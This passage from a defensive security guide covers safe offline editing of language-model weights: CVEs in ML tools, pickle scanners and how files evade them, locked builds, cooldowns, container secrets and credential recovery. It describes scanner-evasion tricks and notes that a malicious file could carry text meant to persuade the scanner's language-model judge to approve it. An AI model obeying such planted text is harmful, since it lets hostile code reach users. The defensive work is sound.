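The version number given for CVE-2025-46567, 1.0.0, is doubtful because that release seems never to have existed. piwheels' *llamafactory*, which lists the package's releases, did not include it in June 2026, more than a year after NVD published its entry. GitLab's *GHSA-f2f7-gj54-6vpv* (2025) links to a source code change that is probably the fix. Anyone who uses the script should check that its `torch.load` call includes `weights_only=True`.

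Even a clear fix can take months to reach users. Mend.io's *CVE-2025-53002* (2025) dates the flaw's publication to 26 June 2025, but users had no fixed release to install until version 0.9.4, which piwheels dates to 31 December.

Other model software has had similar flaws:

- LMDeploy, a toolkit for compressing and serving models, hard-coded `trust_remote_code=True` with no way to turn it off, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026). The entry stresses that the user chooses the model, so an outsider cannot simply trigger the flaw over the network. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) shows that the affected calls include some that read only configuration files.
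- vLLM, which runs models and could serve to score the candidates in a search, also had the setting hard-coded in two files. Endor Labs points out that this undermined the protection for users who had explicitly set it to `False`.
- Diffusers, a library for image-generation models, ran repository code despite `trust_remote_code=False`. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that the check was in the download function, so any route that skipped the download also skipped the check. Local components were one such route.
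- Transformers itself loaded files from Trax, an older framework, unsafely. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025071813* (2025) lists a patch.

The LLaMA-Factory script shows that conversion tools can have these flaws, and LMDeploy's affected package includes quantisation. None of these records concerns mergekit, but this is weak evidence that it is safe, because a tool nobody has examined closely would also have no recorded flaws.

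Flaws in vLLM and Diffusers allowed remote code to run even when the user had refused it. A setting inside a tool depends on the tool's own code to enforce it correctly, while limits enforced from outside do not.

### How scanners inspect model files

A model scanner checks a pickle file for signs of danger without running its instructions. Most list the functions the file would import and compare them with a list of permitted or forbidden names. Hugging Face runs one such scanner, PickleScan, on uploaded pickle files. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face also uses the antivirus program ClamAV and scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle, another model hub, does not publicly document any malware or pickle scanning of uploaded models.

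Function names alone are a poor guide to whether a file is malicious. Attackers can use `getattr`, which fetches a part of an object by name, but YOLO model files also use it to rebuild the model. In the collection that Qin and colleagues assembled, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 pickle files "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. With about a third of files marked "caution", users may well learn to ignore the warnings.

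Scanners also miss attacks, partly because they may search an archive for its pickle differently from the framework that later loads the file. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven files from earlier research that exploit this difference, and none of the scanners could analyse any of the files.

The other reason is that a file can hide the name of the function it will call. Pickle allows a short code number in place of a function's full name, and Python looks the number up in a table. A malicious file can change the table first and then use the number, so the dangerous name never appears where a scanner would look for it. Qin and colleagues built two files this way. ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, passed both as clean. PickleScan flagged them, but only because it did not recognise the import that gives access to the table.

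### How often scanners fail

In *Beyond F1*, eBay researchers Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested how often scanners reach any verdict. They built 170 pickle and PyTorch files and grouped variants of the same file into 145 families, of which 70 families were malicious, 65 benign and 10 deliberately damaged. They ran ModelScan, Fickling (from the security company Trail of Bits) and ModelAudit (from Promptfoo) on every file.

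ModelScan classified 67 families, all correctly, but failed to finish scanning 48 of the 70 malicious families. If a user or a script treats "scan incomplete" the same as "no threat found", most of the attacks get through despite the scanner's 100 percent accuracy on completed scans. An incomplete scan should count as a failed one.

ModelAudit gave a verdict on every labelled family and flagged all 70 malicious ones, but also 60 of the 65 benign ones. Fickling gave a verdict on 110 labelled families, 60 malicious and 50 benign, and flagged them all, so its warnings did not distinguish malicious families from benign ones. Adding the other scanners to ModelAudit caught no further attacks and removed no false alarms.

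These results come from artificial files, and the benign ones included unusual constructions that a cautious scanner might reasonably flag. The false-alarm rates therefore don't indicate how often a scanner would wrongly flag ordinary downloads. The large number of unfinished scans is harder to dismiss, because Qin and colleagues also found that ModelScan failed on about a fifth of a collection of mostly real models.

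DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, tries to judge how a file uses a function instead of relying on its name. It works as follows:

1. It lets the real framework open the file, so that it finds the same pickle data that normal loading would.
2. It intercepts the pickle before any risky instruction runs and simulates the instructions, recording each import, call and change without performing it.
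3. It discards the routine steps. For one malicious model from Hugging Face, this reduced 258 recorded steps to two, which showed the file importing `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code, and calling it on the attacker's text.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which decides whether they look like ordinary model loading or an attack.

The researchers compared it with three other scanners on 959 benign and 92 malicious files. The error rates in the table cover only files that the scanner could analyse.

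| Scanner | Files analysed, of 1,051 | False alarms on benign files | Missed malicious files | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

DITTO's lead is large, but it would probably be smaller on a random sample of downloads. About two thirds of the files came from the researchers' own study of where existing scanners fall short, including the 21 false alarms from Hugging Face and the files built to evade scanners.

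The result also depends on the language model that makes the final decision. The figures in the table are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no errors. A malicious file could also contain text meant to persuade the language model to approve it. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed. The default setup sends the recorded steps to an outside service, so it has to run while the machine still has a network connection.

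### Whether a clean scan justifies an unconfined run

Any pickle file is worth scanning, and an older model may have no safetensors version to use instead. A scan takes seconds and gives any warning before the file's code runs. This may keep hostile code from running at all, whereas code running in a container can still tamper with the output weights. In Qin and colleagues' test, PickleScan, a free tool that Hugging Face already applies, caught every malicious file it could read.

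A clean scan is not enough reason to run a tool unconfined. DITTO missed none of the 92 attacks in its test, but at 95 percent confidence its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. That estimate assumes future attacks resemble the ones in the test, and they may not, because the scanners are public and an attacker can try a file against them before uploading it. Kellas and colleagues made two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by using functions that the scanners did not list and the other by calling listed functions indirectly.

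A pickle scan also does not examine most of the code that runs, including the tool, its dependencies and the Python files in a model repository. The Axolotl flaw could let repository code run even if every weight file was safetensors, and the compromised versions of LiteLLM and lightning could run code without a model file. Lan and colleagues add that such scanners cannot detect a backdoor, meaning harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

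Both inputs in the example merge are safetensors files, so a pickle scanner has nothing to examine. A clean result would be correct, but it wouldn't cover mergekit or the packages it installs.

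## Fetching and building before the network is cut

Hostile code can run before any weights change, so the usual remedy is to split the work into two phases. A disposable environment with network access first downloads and builds everything the run needs, and then a container without network access edits the weights.

Code can steal private data only if it can both read the data and send it out. The connected phase therefore contains only public software and public models. Private weights or training data may be present only after the network is cut, when code has no direct way to send them anywhere. Malicious code that arrives with the tool can still run in this second phase and damage the output.

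The separation works only if files move in one direction. If someone reconnects the container halfway through a run to fetch a missing package, any hostile code inside it has access to both the data and the network.

A disposable environment is a fresh virtual machine or container that the researcher deletes afterwards. It has no access to the home directory, SSH keys or cloud logins. A rented machine should have no cloud permissions of its own either, because the agent-framework payload requested new tokens from Azure. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that builds should also be allowed outbound connections only to an approved list. This gives only partial protection, because the list must include GitHub, and the lightning payload fetched one of its components from there.

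The Qwen models are public, so this download needs no access token. A restricted model would need a read-only one.

### Step 1: choose a release and a commit

A commit is one exact state of the source code, which Git usually identifies by a 40-character hash. A tag is a label that ties a version number to a commit. The researcher should record the version number because security notices use it, and the commit because people with write access can move a tag to a different commit. PyPI advises maintainers to refer to commits for the same reason.

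Another useful check is whether the version on PyPI has a matching release on GitHub. The security company StepSecurity found no tag, release or build record in Microsoft's repository for three malicious versions of the Azure Durable Functions package. *Lightning Got Owned* (Hopper, 2026) reports that the malicious lightning versions had no GitHub release either. The check takes a minute and would have raised suspicion in both cases. It offers much less protection against an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, when the malware came out of the project's own release process.

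### Step 2: resolve the dependencies

A tool usually accepts a range of versions for each dependency. A resolver picks one version of each so that they all fit together, including the dependencies of dependencies. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *how to pin dependencies with hashes in uv* gives the basic command for uv, a fast Python installer. With limits on file type and date, a researcher working on 2 December 2026 could run:

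```
uv pip compile mergekit/pyproject.toml build.in \
  --generate-hashes --only-binary :all: \
  --exclude-newer 2026-11-25 -o requirements.txt
```

The file `build.in` lists two extra packages, `setuptools` and `pip==26.3`, which the image build uses later. The result, `requirements.txt`, is a lock file that gives one exact version of every package and the hashes of its files. MLflow's *Secure Installs* describes the same step with another tool, pip-compile. According to PyPI, `pip freeze` records versions without hashes, so it can't replace this step.

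The option `--only-binary :all:` excludes packages that come only as source. A resolver may have to run a source package's build script to learn what the package depends on, so resolving dependencies can execute untrusted code and belongs in the disposable environment. If a dependency has no wheel, the researcher can exempt it by name after reading its build script.

### What a matching hash proves

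A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 hexadecimal digits computed from a file's contents. Changing one byte changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A match therefore shows that the installer received the same file the researcher hashed earlier.

According to Debian's copy of pip's documentation, a version pin relies on PyPI and on the certificates that secure the connection, while a hash still protects the user if either is compromised. PyPI also still accepts new files for releases less than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). An attacker with a stolen publishing token could therefore add a malicious wheel to a version that the researcher had already pinned, and pip might choose it as the better fit for the machine. PyPI knows of no such attack, but a list of hashes would block one.

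The hash has to come from the researcher's own record. PyPI also supplies a hash with each download, which pip uses to catch damaged files, but pip's *Secure installs* warns that this hash doesn't usefully protect against tampering because it comes from the same remote source as the file.

A hash does not show that a file is harmless. Someone who resolved dependencies while LiteLLM 1.82.8 was online would have recorded the malware's hash, and pip would have accepted the file as correct. PyPI's *pip* page describes the index as a place for distributing packages, "not a service for auditing them". The page also shows signed records of who published each file, but such a record would not have exposed LiteLLM's October release, because the project's own pipeline signed it.

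Pinning stops code from changing between runs. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts a demonstration in which a harmless script named a dependency without fixing its version. The attacker could publish a malicious version later, so a reviewer who read everything at the start would have found nothing. A pin would have blocked the malicious version, but many projects lacked one. Willison (2026) relays an analysis of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, which found that 88 percent had no version limit that would have kept out the March malware.

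A lock file also helps after an attack becomes public. SafeDep, another security company, published the hashes of both malicious lightning wheels, so a researcher can search old lock files for them in seconds.

### How long to wait before taking a new release

The `--exclude-newer` date in the command above makes uv ignore anything uploaded in the past week. The following times until discovery or removal show how much this delay can help. The figures for lightning and LiteLLM are repeated from earlier, and the others come from PyPI, GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* and Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026).

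| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|
| lightning, April 2026 | 42 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| chalk and debug (JavaScript), September 2025 | about 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| axios (JavaScript), March 2026 | about 3 hours |
| telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| s1ngularity attack (JavaScript) | about 4 hours |

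A 12-hour delay would have blocked all of these attacks, and seven days is 42 times the longest window among them. The reason to wait a full week is that some attacks take longer to discover. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review of ten attacks in which eight had windows of less than a week. GitHub chose three days as the default for Dependabot, its service for proposing updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64.3 percent of early adopters of Dependabot's delay who set a general waiting period chose seven days.

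The table makes waiting look more effective than it is, because it includes only attacks that were caught, nearly all on packages with many users. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes a campaign that had run for almost ten weeks by 2 December 2026, with some of its packages still on PyPI. Each had at most a few hundred downloads in mid-November. A niche package for editing weights is more like those packages than like axios, so waiting a week offers less protection.

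Waiting may also work less well as more people do it. User reports helped PyPI catch the LiteLLM malware in March, and they would have come later if everyone had waited. Security companies examine new releases before users report problems, and three of them caught the agent-framework malware this way. But Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to keep their code dormant until the waiting period has passed.

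The main drawback of delaying new releases by a week is that security fixes are delayed too. Dependabot exempts these fixes, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Users of pip and uv have to make the exception themselves, so PyPI recommends pairing the delay with a vulnerability scanner. Setting pip's `--uploaded-prior-to` option to `P0D` lifts the delay for one command, but it also admits brand-new versions of the package's dependencies. uv allows a narrower exception for a single package.

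For an offline merge, a week's delay usually matters little. LLaMA-Factory's users waited about six months for a fix to one published flaw, and another week would have lengthened that wait by 4 percent. An old lock file is more dangerous because it keeps package versions in use after flaws are found in them. The researcher should resolve the dependencies again at the start of each project and whenever a scanner reports a serious flaw.

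A fixed date, as in the command above, selects the same packages months later. A sliding limit suits a machine-wide default, and pipx's *Dependency cooldown* gives `--uploaded-prior-to P7D` for pip and `--exclude-newer P7D` for uv. Whoever sets a default should test it on a package released that day. Tanaka and colleagues found a project that had written `default: 4` where Dependabot required `default-days: 4`, so the setting did not delay any updates.

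### Step 3: build the image

A container image is the packaged file system from which a container starts. This build file installs the locked packages and then the tool:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.12-slim@sha256:BASE_DIGEST
COPY requirements.txt /build/
RUN python -m pip install --require-hashes \
    --only-binary :all: -r /build/requirements.txt
COPY mergekit/ /build/mergekit/
RUN --network=none python -m pip install \
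    --no-deps --no-build-isolation /build/mergekit
RUN --network=none mergekit-yaml --help
```

The first line fixes the base image by its digest, a SHA-256 hash that covers the image's description and, through it, the image's contents. `BASE_DIGEST` is a placeholder for the real value. Base images should have the same waiting period as packages, because *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the October malware reached Docker as well as PyPI.

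With `--require-hashes`, pip stops if any package, including an indirect dependency, lacks a pinned version or a hash. The next step installs mergekit from the chosen commit. `--no-deps` keeps pip from fetching anything the lock file missed, and `--no-build-isolation` makes pip use the locked setuptools instead of downloading another copy.

The folder that holds the build file should contain nothing else of value, because a careless `COPY . .` copies any .env file in that folder into the image.

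When the build finishes, `docker image inspect` shows the image's SHA-256 identifier. In the disconnected phase, the researcher should start the image by that identifier, because a name can later point to a different image. Rebuilding from the same file normally gives a new identifier because timestamps differ, so the researcher should also archive the image with `docker save`.

### Why a clean installation proves little

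Two lines of the build file can run code from hostile packages. The second pip command starts Python after the first has installed every dependency, so any startup code in those packages runs. The final line quickly tests that the tool works by importing mergekit and many of its dependencies. Many build files run such a test with the network on, but here `--network=none` disables the network for both commands.

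The lightning attack shows why the import test should run without a network. According to SafeDep's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised*, the payload downloaded Bun only if the machine had no copy. An import test with a network would have left Bun in the image, where the payload could use it after the network was cut. Without a network or an existing copy of Bun, the payload could not have started its main script.

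A test that only installed the package would have missed the same attack, because installation did not run the malicious code. Even importing the package could appear harmless, because the main script exited immediately if it found Russian language or time-zone settings.

The DevGating packages encrypted their payload, using as the key the name of a module that a real project would usually have loaded already. A scanner that imported the package alone could not decrypt it. Island, the company that found the campaign, recommends testing with common libraries loaded, which would expose this trick but not one keyed to a date or a file name.

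### Step 4: download the models and datasets

The model should be downloaded in a second disposable environment, separate from the tool's. If the two shared an environment, a hostile dependency could alter the weights before anyone recorded their checksums.

A Hugging Face repository is a Git repository, so its default branch, `main`, can change from one day to the next. The researcher copies the current commit hash from the repository's history and requests that revision:

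```
hf download Qwen/Qwen3-8B --revision COMMIT \
  --include "*.safetensors" --include "*.json" \
  --include "*.txt" --local-dir inputs/Qwen3-8B
```

The patterns leave out pickle files and Python code. Some newer repositories need one more pattern because they keep the chat template in a separate .jinja file. The template arranges a conversation into the text format the model expects.

Datasets need the same treatment, with `--repo-type dataset` added. Quantising tools often run calibration text through the model to choose how to round its weights, and many fetch a default set by name when they start. Evaluation programs fetch test questions the same way. The plain merge needs neither calibration text nor test questions, but a search needs its test questions on disk before the network is cut.

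### Steps 5 to 7: checksums, scans and read-only files

The host should compute the checksums with its own software and keep the list where no container can write to it:

```
find inputs merge.yml -type f -not -path '*/.cache/*' \
  -exec sha256sum {} + > manifest.sha256
```

Running `sha256sum -c manifest.sha256` will later report any file that has changed. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file, and comparing it with the local file's hash detects a damaged download or tampering in the download environment. It can't detect tampering on Hugging Face itself, for the same reason that PyPI's own hashes can't detect tampering on PyPI.

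Scanning comes next, while the scanners can still fetch current data. Any pickle file needs a completed model scan. A vulnerability scanner checks the lock file for known flaws. The researcher should also look for startup files in the image without starting Python:

```
docker run --rm --network none --entrypoint find IMAGE_ID \
  / \( -name '*.pth' -o -name 'sitecustomize.py' \)
```

A match is a reason to read the file, but it does not prove an attack, since setuptools itself installs a .pth file with an import line.

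Finally, `chmod -R a-w inputs` removes write permission from the inputs. This only guards against accidents. A program running as the files' owner can restore the permission, so the container has to enforce read-only access from outside.

### The manifest for the example merge

A manifest lists every input so another person can get the same files and confirm they match. In the table below, "record" marks a value that depends on the release, the revision or the build.

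| Item | Source | Revision | Size | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pip wheel | PyPI | 26.3 | 2.0 MB | f3b60b20…940fad13 |
| Other packages | PyPI | versions in requirements.txt | record | in requirements.txt |
| mergekit source archive | GitHub, arcee-ai/mergekit | release and commit | record | record |
| Base image | Docker Hub, python | 3.12-slim | record | image digest |
| Finished image | local build | build date | record | image identifier |
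| Qwen3-8B-Base weights | Hugging Face, Qwen/Qwen3-8B-Base | commit | about 16.4 GB | one per file |
| Qwen3-8B weights, five files | Hugging Face, Qwen/Qwen3-8B | commit | about 16.4 GB | one per file |
| Qwen3-8B config.json | same repository | same commit | 728 bytes | record |
| Base model's config.json | base repository | same commit as its weights | record | record |
| Weight indexes, one per model | both repositories | same commits | record | one per file |
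| Main tokenizer files, one per model | both repositories | same commits | 11.4 MB and 7.03 MB | one per file |
| Other tokenizer and settings files | both repositories | same commits | record | one per file |
| merge.yml | the researcher | date | 176 bytes | record |

The table shortens pip's hash, but the real manifest needs all 64 digits of every hash. It also needs the entry for merge.yml, because changing one digit in that 176-byte file changes almost every weight in the output.

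### Files people forget

A tool that has always run with a network may have been downloading small files without its user noticing. Once the network is gone, their absence causes errors like these, though the wording varies between versions:

| Missing item | What happens |
|---|---|
| Weight index (model.safetensors.index.json) | The loader reports that it found no weights, although all five files are there |
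| config.json | The loader can't identify the architecture, or reports a connection error after looking for the file online |
| Tokenizer files | The tokenizer fails to load |
| Chat template | The merge succeeds, but a later conversation test stops with an error |
| generation_config.json | No error appears, but the model uses different sampling settings and its replies may change |
| Base model of a LoRA adapter | The adapter's settings give the base model's online name, and the tool fails when it tries to download it |
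| Calibration text | Quantising stops before it has changed any weights |
| Test questions | A search builds its first candidate and then fails when scoring begins |
| Language data for the scorer, such as rules for splitting sentences | Scoring stops with a missing-resource error |
| C compiler | A training tool that compiles GPU code on its first run stops |

Setting `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` puts Hugging Face's libraries in offline mode. They then use local files and attempt no network calls, so loading a missing file fails quickly instead of causing repeated connection attempts. Other code can ignore the setting, so it is not a security measure.

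A rehearsal with small models can find most of these gaps with little compute. The researcher can merge the base and conversational versions of Qwen3-0.6B, at about 1.2 GB each, in a container with no network, then load the result and ask it a question. If something is missing, the researcher adds it in the connected phase and updates the manifest before starting the long run. The rehearsal doesn't show whether the 8B folders are complete, so they need to be checked separately against each repository's file list.

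## Restricting credentials

The example merge uses public models and public packages, so the researcher can download, build and merge without logging in to anything. Only publishing the result takes a credential. For other projects, the researcher can go through the steps and ask what each one has to log in to:

| Step | Credential needed | Where it may be present |
|---|---|---|
| Download packages, tools and public models | none | – |
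| Download a gated model | read-only token for that model | the model's download environment |
| Merge, fine-tune, prune or quantise | none | – |
| Upload the result | write token for one repository | a clean upload environment |

Hugging Face releases gated models, such as Llama and Gemma, only to users who have accepted their licences. According to *Security*, Intel's guide to its containers for running models, only the download needs the Hugging Face token, so a container that starts afterwards can run without it.

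Some tools seem to need a credential while they edit. A fine-tuning tool may report its progress to an online dashboard, but it can usually write the log to disk for the researcher to upload later. A search may use a commercial model to grade the candidates' answers. A program outside the container can then hold the key, send the answers to the model and return the scores. This protects the key but again lets data leave the container, and a hostile tool could hide private text in the answers.

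### Hugging Face tokens and their scopes

Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists three kinds:

- A read token can read every repository that its owner can read, including private ones and those of the owner's organisations.
- A write token can also change every repository to which its owner has write access.
- A fine-grained token covers only the resources and actions that its owner selects, such as reading one model.

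A thief can use a stolen read token to download all the owner's private models and datasets, but not to alter a model. Hugging Face therefore suggests accessing a gated model with a fine-grained token that can read only that model.

A reply on the company's forum, in *What boxes to check to access hugging face tokens*, gives looser advice. It recommends ticking read access to all public gated repositories and to everything under the user's own name. The user doesn't need the second permission to access another publisher's gated model, and granting it would expose the user's private models. The reply rightly leaves the write and billing permissions unticked.

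These limits also apply to Xet, Hugging Face's storage system for large files. Xet issues its own tokens, but according to Hugging Face's *Xet documentation*, users cannot use a read-only Hugging Face token to get a Xet token with write access.

Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, so that the owner can cancel one without disturbing the rest. In a disposable environment, the researcher can enter the token without saving it:

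```
read -rs HF_TOKEN && export HF_TOKEN
```

The first command reads the value from the keyboard without showing it, so the value doesn't appear on the screen or in the shell history. By contrast, `hf auth login` saves a token on disk. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the default browser login also renews the token automatically as long as the user keeps using it.

For the upload, the researcher creates an empty repository in the browser and then a fine-grained token that can write only to it. A fresh container with nothing but the `hf` program gets read-only access to the merged folder:

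```
hf upload RESEARCHER/qwen3-8b-merge ./merged .
```

Naming the output folder, as here, is safer because the shorter `hf upload NAME . .` publishes everything in the current folder, including any .env file. The researcher deletes the token after the upload finishes. A team that wants a second person to review the files can add `--create-pr`, which submits them as a proposal for the repository's owner to accept.

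Automated build jobs can avoid stored tokens. Hugging Face's Trusted Publishers feature exchanges proof of the job's identity for a short-lived token at the start of each run. This leaves no long-lived token to steal, but someone who takes over the build job can still publish. IT-Administrator notes that LiteLLM had adopted a feature of the same name for its releases before the October attack.

### Limits an organisation can set

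By default, any member's token works on the organisation's repositories to the extent of that member's rights, so one leaked read token can expose every private model that the member can see. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management* offers paying organisations two stricter policies:

| Policy | Read and write tokens | Fine-grained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Default | accepted | accepted |
| Fine-grained only | rejected | accepted |
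| Administrator approval | rejected | accepted after approval |

Under the approval policy, Hugging Face automatically approves administrators' own fine-grained tokens and notifies nobody, so the most powerful accounts get the least review. But administrators can see all tokens in one list and look for those that grant too much access or are unused.

On the Enterprise plan, an organisation can also create service accounts, which belong to the organisation rather than to a person. The October attack on LiteLLM shows what can happen without one. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that the company's experimental agent system only needed to propose code changes on GitHub, but its developers gave it the organisation owner's personal token without reducing its scope. When the attacker used that token to make sensitive changes, GitHub did not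 require a second factor, because the token had already passed that check.

### How secrets get into a container

A new container has none of the user's files or environment variables. Secrets get in because somebody passes them in, often for convenience.

**Environment variables.** Docker gives a container the variables that the user names and those that the image sets. Loading a whole .env file exposes every key in it, even if the tool needs only one.

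**Mounted home directories.** Mounting the home directory saves the user from thinking about paths, but it gives the container access to almost everything that credential-stealing malware looks for. This includes Docker's configuration file, which may hold image registry logins that are encoded but not encrypted, and the shell history, with any token the user has typed into a command. Intel's guide warns against typing `-e HF_TOKEN=hf_abc123` for this reason and suggests reading the value from a file. That keeps the token out of the history, but every process in the container can still read the variable.

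**SSH agents.** An SSH agent is a program that holds the user's unlocked keys and signs login requests for other programs. Those programs contact the agent through a socket, a file used for communication between processes. Some people mount this socket in a container so that Git can fetch private code. Code inside the container can't copy the keys through the socket, but it can use them to log in to the user's servers while the container runs. Removing the container's network access doesn't close the socket, but it prevents the code from reaching those servers.

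**Image layers.** Docker builds an image in layers, so if one instruction copies in a token and a later one deletes it, the token remains in the earlier layer, and anyone with the image can extract it. A token passed as a build argument can appear in `docker history`. Docker's build secrets avoid both problems by making a file available to a single instruction without storing it in the image. The example image needs no secrets.

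**Cloud services.** On a rented machine, a program can often request temporary credentials from the provider's metadata service, which answers at a fixed network address, even after every key file has been deleted. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that the malware attackers put into Trivy in March queried two such addresses at Amazon. Renting the machine without cloud permissions, as in the connected phase, prevents programs from getting credentials this way.

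A credential can also give malware a way to send data out. The Trivy malware first tried to send the stolen data to an address that imitated Aqua's. If that failed and it had found a suitable GitHub token, it used the token to create a public repository named tpcp-docs in the victim's account and uploaded the encrypted data there. A filter that allows traffic to GitHub would not have blocked this upload.

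### The recipe that shares the whole Hugging Face folder

Many instructions for running models in Docker, including the sample command on Qwen's page for the base model, contain a pair of options like these:

```
-v ~/.cache/huggingface:/root/.cache/huggingface
-e HF_TOKEN=...
```

The first is there to save a second download of the model. It also shares the user's saved token. Hugging Face's *Environment variables* gives the default locations:

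| Path | Contents |
|---|---|
| ~/.cache/huggingface | everything below |
| ~/.cache/huggingface/token | the active access token |
| ~/.cache/huggingface/hub | downloaded models and datasets |

The login command also writes a file named stored_tokens to the same folder, and that file can hold several tokens. A container started without `-e HF_TOKEN` therefore still gets a token. According to Intel's guide, the container then logs in as the user, and a gated model that works on one machine fails on every other.

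Passing a narrow token in `HF_TOKEN` does not protect the token saved on disk. Hugging Face's libraries use `HF_TOKEN` first, but malware can read the saved token from its file. A read-only mount would stop the tool from altering cached models, but the tool could still read the token.

The download command for the example merge put the models in a folder of their own, so that folder is all the container needs:

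```
-v "$PWD/inputs:/inputs:ro"
```

The download leaves a subfolder named .cache/huggingface inside each model's folder, which holds only information about the downloaded files. If a model is already in the main cache, the researcher can mount that model's folder, such as hub/models--Qwen--Qwen3-8B, also read-only. Mounting the whole hub folder would not expose a token stored in its default location, but it would expose every other cached model, including private ones.

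### Listing the secrets a container can see

The following script lists likely secrets without printing their values. The researcher saves it on the host as `secrets-check.sh`:

```
echo "Variables:"
env -0 | cut -z -d= -f1 | tr '\0' '\n' | sort
echo "Files and sockets:"
find / \( -path /proc -o -path /sys \) -prune -o \
  \( -name token -o -name stored_tokens -o -name '.env*' \
  -o -name '*credentials*' -o -name .netrc \
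  -o -name '*_history' -o -path '*/.ssh/*' \
  -o -path '*/.docker/config.json' \
  -o -path '/run/secrets/*' -o -type s \) -print 2>/dev/null
echo "Cloud metadata:"
timeout 2 bash -c ': < /dev/tcp/169.254.169.254/80' \
  2>/dev/null && echo "reachable"
```

and runs it in the container that will do the work:

```
docker run --rm -i RUN_OPTIONS --entrypoint sh \
  IMAGE_ID < secrets-check.sh
```

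`RUN_OPTIONS` stands for the exact options of the real run, because one extra mount can change the result. For the example merge, the list should contain ordinary variables such as `PATH` and no secret files. The official Python 3.12 image also sets `GPG_KEY`, which identifies a public key and is not a secret. A file inside a Python package folder is usually source code whose name resembles that of a secret file. A line that ends in `docker.sock` is serious because a program that can use that socket controls Docker on the host and can start a new container with the whole home directory mounted.

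The script finds careless mounts and variables, which are the usual problem. It won't find a token that somebody pasted into a notebook, and its output may be unreliable if a hostile package replaced the image's `find` program during the build. Running `docker history --no-trunc IMAGE_ID` on the host shows whether any build instruction contains a secret.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a working key that gives access to nothing and alerts its owner when anyone tries it. A common kind is an Amazon cloud key for an empty account, stored in a file where credential-stealing malware is likely to look. No legitimate program has a reason to use the key, so an alert almost certainly means somebody has read the file. If each environment has its own decoy, the alert also shows which environment the key leaked from.

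Decoy credentials belong in the connected phase. The attackers behind LiteLLM's October release tested stolen Amazon keys within hours, so a decoy key among them could have alerted its owner the same day. Many thieves are slower or test only some of the credentials they steal, and a careful one may recognise a decoy and not use it.

The cloud provider sends an alert when someone tries to use a decoy key. Malware in a container without network access can read the key but can neither use it nor send it to someone who could, so the absence of an alert during an offline merge is no evidence that the tool is clean. An alert weeks later might mean that the malware hid the key in the output files and that the key left the machine when the researcher published them.

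### What to do after a suspected exposure

Suspicion that a credential has been stolen is reason enough to revoke it, for example when a user learns from a security notice that they installed a malicious version of a tool, or finds a token in a public commit. Waiting for proof gives the thief more time, and proof may never come. IT-Administrator reports LiteLLM's warning that a machine can be compromised even if a search for the known malicious files finds nothing. According to Help Net Security, the Aikido researcher Ilyas Makari pointed out to LiteLLM users that installing a clean version does not help with keys that have already been stolen.

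LiteLLM's team overwrote the commit that contained its master key and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it in the 136 days before an attacker used it. Overwriting a commit removes it only from the visible history. Anyone who fetched the commit still has a copy, and GitHub may still serve it to people who know its hash, so only revoking the key ends the exposure.

Aqua did replace its credentials, but not all at once. Attackers had stolen a privileged token from Trivy's build system in late February, and the team started replacing credentials on 1 March. The Trivy advisory, in GCVE's copy, describes the replacement as "not atomic" and says that it took a few days. During that time an old token that still worked could have been used as follows:

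1. The attacker holds token A, which can read the place where the project keeps its secrets.
2. The team creates token B to replace another stolen token and stores it there.
3. The attacker uses A to copy B.
4. The team revokes A, and the attacker carries on with B.

Aqua considers this a possible explanation but has not shown that it happened. It did establish that some credentials remained valid and that the attacker used them to publish malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. The company thought it had contained that attack the same evening, but the attacker published two more malicious images on 22 March.

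Credentials need to be revoked before they are replaced, because an attacker can use them faster than anyone can replace them by hand. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) dates the build jobs that the attacker used to steal two engineers' tokens to a single minute on 10 October. Organisations replace keys gradually because revoking them all at once stops their services. A researcher who edits models on a workstation seldom has that problem and loses perhaps an afternoon of access.

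A sound order for the recovery is:

1. **Disconnect the machine** and do everything else from a different, clean device. Starting Python on the affected machine may start the malware again.
2. **List every credential the process could reach.** For a tool that ran in a container, this is what the script above found, plus anything in the mounted folders. For one that ran directly on the host, it is everything the user could open, including browser sessions and keys in an SSH agent. LiteLLM advised users to change every password and access key within the affected computer's reach, as Martin reports.
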